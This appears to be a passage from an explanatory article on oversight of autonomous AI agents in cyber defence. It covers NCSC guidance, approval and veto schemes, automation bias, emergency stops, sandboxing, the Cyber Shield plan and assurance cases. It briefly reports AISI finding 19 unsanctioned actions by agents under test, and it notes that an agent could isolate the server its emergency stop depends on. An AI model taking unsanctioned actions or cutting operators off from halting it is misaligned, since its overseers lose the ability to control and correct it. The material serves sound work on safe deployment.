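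In Global Security Mag's *AI set to help cyber attackers more than defenders, UK official warns*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects that the NCSC understates the attackers' constraints. An attacker whose agent contacts the wrong target or reveals who runs it may go to prison, he argues, while an engineer whose agent breaks remote access faces an outage review. He recommends approving classes of low-risk, reversible actions in advance and keeping human approval for actions with broad or uncertain effects. In practice, this is close to Chismon's advice. They disagree more about how hard the remaining problem is. Krell treats it as a governance problem, while Chismon says that making autonomous defence safe enough is still unsolved.

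Chismon's argument is stronger, because an organisation can't approve a class of low-risk actions until it knows which actions belong in it. He called for research on proving that supposedly low-risk actions really are low-risk. He asks, for example, whether AI could analyse traffic logs and prove that an organisation knows every route its clients use to connect. Logs alone seem unlikely to be enough, since a month of them may not include a connection that people use once a year. His other example, in which an AI examines a system's programs and works out every network call they could make, might fill this gap because it would include calls that have not yet happened.

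### Approval, veto and autonomy within bounds

The NCSC had already given advice on human oversight in August, in interim guidance for any organisation running autonomous agents. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* describes the guidance's three arrangements. With a human in the loop, a person approves each action before it happens. With a human on the loop, a person watches and can intervene. With a human out of the loop, the agent acts without review. For higher-risk uses, the NCSC recommends combining human oversight with technical limits, and making a named person or group responsible for the agent.

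Requiring approval before each action gives the most protection in principle, but it takes a lot of reviewers' time. The detector described earlier raises about 1,010 alarms a day. If each took three minutes to review, the work would fill about 50 hours a day and require more than six analysts on eight-hour shifts. A second inspection could reduce the requests to about 11 a day, of which ten would be genuine. But a reviewer who approved all 11 without reading them would be right about ten and have little reason to suspect the other one.

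Experiments outside cyber defence suggest that people do become careless in this way. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave some participants in a simulated flight task a computer aid that was usually, but not always, right. These participants missed events that the aid did not flag, and followed its wrong advice even when reliable instruments contradicted it. People without the aid did better on the monitoring task.

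Time pressure makes such mistakes harder to catch. In March 2003 a US Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado aircraft near the Kuwaiti border, killing both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as a missile heading for the battery. According to the British Ministry of Defence's accident summary, the operators had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and their training had focused on recognising threats, not false alarms. A security analyst may have more time and better information, so neither case shows how often analysts would catch an agent's errors. An organisation could measure this by mixing known false alarms into the approval requests its analysts receive.

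If nobody responds, an agent that needs approval does nothing, while an agent subject to a veto goes ahead. If an agent announces each host it plans to isolate and waits 60 seconds for an objection, it is in effect fully autonomous, with a one-minute delay, whenever the analyst is asleep. At the earlier limit of ten hosts a minute, even an alert analyst would have six seconds per decision. In May 2026 the NCSC and its partner agencies in four other countries warned that problems are harder to spot when agents act faster than people can review their actions, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*.

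Under autonomy within bounds, people decide beforehand what the agent may do and then leave individual decisions to it. This gives them time to consult the owners of the affected machines, but they don't know the circumstances of any particular attack. The NCSC suggests running experiments during office hours at first, and extending them to nights and weekends once the controls have proved effective. This is a sensible way to limit harm, but the agent is most useful at night, when analysts take longest to respond.

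An organisation can also let the agent act at once but make the action temporary. Suppose the agent isolates a laptop and an analyst has an hour to confirm the decision. If the analyst rejects it, the software reconnects the laptop. This keeps the response fast and limits the disruption from a false alarm. The organisation must still decide what happens if no analyst replies, because if the software reconnected an infected laptop automatically, an attacker could wait out the hour.

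### Stopping an agent that goes wrong

The August advice also says organisations "should always be able to 'pull the plug'" and halt an agent immediately. CIR Magazine's *NCSC* links this advice to AISI's finding of 19 unsanctioned actions by agents being tested. According to Turner, stopping the agent's process may not be enough, so operators should also be able to cut its network access and its connection to the model it runs on.

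When operators stop a defensive agent, the machines it has isolated stay isolated, and commands it has already sent may still be waiting to run. Operators therefore need a way to cancel those commands and reconnect machines without the agent's help. The emergency stop must not depend on any server the agent can isolate, or the agent could cut operators off from it. An intruder could also use the stop to switch off the defence, so operators need to protect it as carefully as an administrator's password. They also need a playbook ready for defending the network while the agent is stopped.

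The NCSC recommends confining every agent to a sandbox (a restricted environment), denying network access by default, and granting only the permissions its task requires. These limits are harder to apply to an agent whose task is to defend the whole network. One solution is to divide the agent's permissions between several accounts. For example, the account that isolates laptops would have no permissions on servers, so an unexpected command could do only limited harm even if it got past the agent's other restrictions.

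### The plan for a national Cyber Shield

The British government plans to use defensive agents on a much larger scale in a national Cyber Shield, which the NCSC set out in July 2026. ITPro's *The NCSC wants to build an AI-powered 'Cyber Shield'* describes a system that would first find vulnerabilities and threats, then repair weaknesses automatically, and eventually detect and contain breaches. Agents would act under the authority of the organisations that own the systems, so decisions would stay with the people most likely to know what each machine is for. The plans also include automatically blocking known malicious domains nationwide, where a mistake could affect far more than one owner's network.

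Computer Weekly reported that the agents might identify weaknesses and defend against them without human intervention. The NCSC also wants them to be reliable and explainable enough for live systems, and Chismon described that problem as unsolved two months later. In July, CPO Magazine noted that the NCSC had not said when the project would move from blueprint to implementation.

Chismon promised a research agenda on AI for cyber defence, and in October the NCSC added an AI chapter to its book of research problems. In November the NCSC's annual review described Cyber Shield as a programme "to build agentic detection, analysis and response" (NCSC annual review, *Cyber Shield*, 2026).

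Later that month the NCSC said that agentic defence would eventually be the best answer to autonomous attack frameworks, but that such programmes needed time to mature. In the meantime, it recommended measures such as rate limits on requests, tests that block automated visitors, and decoys that no legitimate user would touch. These controls also act without human approval, but people can read their rules beforehand.

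### What commercial products do by default

Some widely used products already take defensive actions without human approval. In 2025, Microsoft's documentation for Defender for Endpoint listed several levels of automation. Full automation let the software quarantine a file or stop a process without approval, and was the default for customers who had joined since August 2020 and had not divided their machines into groups. Another level required approval before the software changed files in the operating system's folders. Such a rule would have prevented much of the damage from McAfee's 2010 update.

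Microsoft also sells a feature called automatic attack disruption, which can cut off a machine or disable a user's account when its detection systems detect an ongoing attack with high confidence. In April 2025 Microsoft said that the feature could contain a compromised domain controller by blocking only certain kinds of traffic, so that staff could still log in. If this works as described, staff would not have to choose between isolating the controller completely and leaving it under the attacker's control.

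These products are consistent with the 2023 finding by Lohn and colleagues that no autonomous cyber-defence system was in operational use. They may use machine learning to detect an attack, but they respond with a limited set of actions that the vendor has prepared, so they are closer to playbooks than to agents that plan a defence. They show that organisations accept automatic responses when the action is narrow.

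A vendor's default confidence threshold can suit one customer and not another. If D is £200,000, a small office that would lose £20,000 from a wrongful isolation should act on alarms that are more than 9% likely to be true, while a hospital that would lose £2 million should act only if that likelihood is above 91%. The vendor may not know what either customer's machines are for.

### What an assurance case would contain

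An organisation that wants to give an agent more authority needs a way to set out its reasons. An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It begins with a specific claim. "The agent is safe" is too vague to test, but an organisation could try to support the claim that its agent may isolate office laptops without approval, with at most ten off the network at a time. The case would then need evidence for several narrower claims:

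- the agent rarely isolates a healthy laptop, based on shadow-mode records, a limited release and attacks by people trying to provoke it;
- isolating a laptop interrupts only its user, based on traffic records and a check for laptops that run a shared service;
- the agent can't isolate servers or exceed the limit of ten, based on its account permissions and tests of its shield;
- staff can reconnect a laptop within ten minutes if the agent fails, based on drills.

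Suppose the limited release covers 1,000 laptops for 30 days without a wrongful isolation. The rule of 3/n then limits the rate to one per 10,000 laptops per day. A company with 5,000 laptops would have at most one wrongful isolation every two days on average. If each costs £200 in lost work, the expected cost is at most £100 a day, which the owner can compare with the damage the agent is likely to prevent.

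The case is at most as strong as its weakest claim, and doubts about the separate claims add up. If the organisation is 95% confident in each of the four claims, the chance that all four are true could be as low as 80%. The case should also list changes that would make it invalid, such as retraining the policy, a supplier replacing the language model, or a merger that joins two networks. After any of these changes, the agent would need approval again until someone had checked the affected claims.

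The case should explain why the organisation needs an agent. Joint guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to consider solutions other than agentic AI for repetitive tasks, since those solutions may carry less risk. If a playbook could isolate the same laptops equally well, its owner would need much less evidence to justify using it.

An assurance case can also become a formality. After a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people, Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors. The people who prepared it had largely assumed the Nimrod was already safe. An organisation that has paid for a defensive agent may make the same mistake, so it should ask people with no stake in the agent's approval to look for evidence against each claim in the assurance case.

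In 2023, Lohn and colleagues asked for guidance on trustworthiness. Such guidance could specify what evidence each class of action requires and who may accept the remaining risk. It could not set a single pass mark, because the threshold depends on C and D, which vary with the action and the network. The NCSC's five criteria help an organisation rank its actions, but the NCSC's August advice leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to accept. For now, two companies could reasonably give the same agent different powers, even with the same test results.
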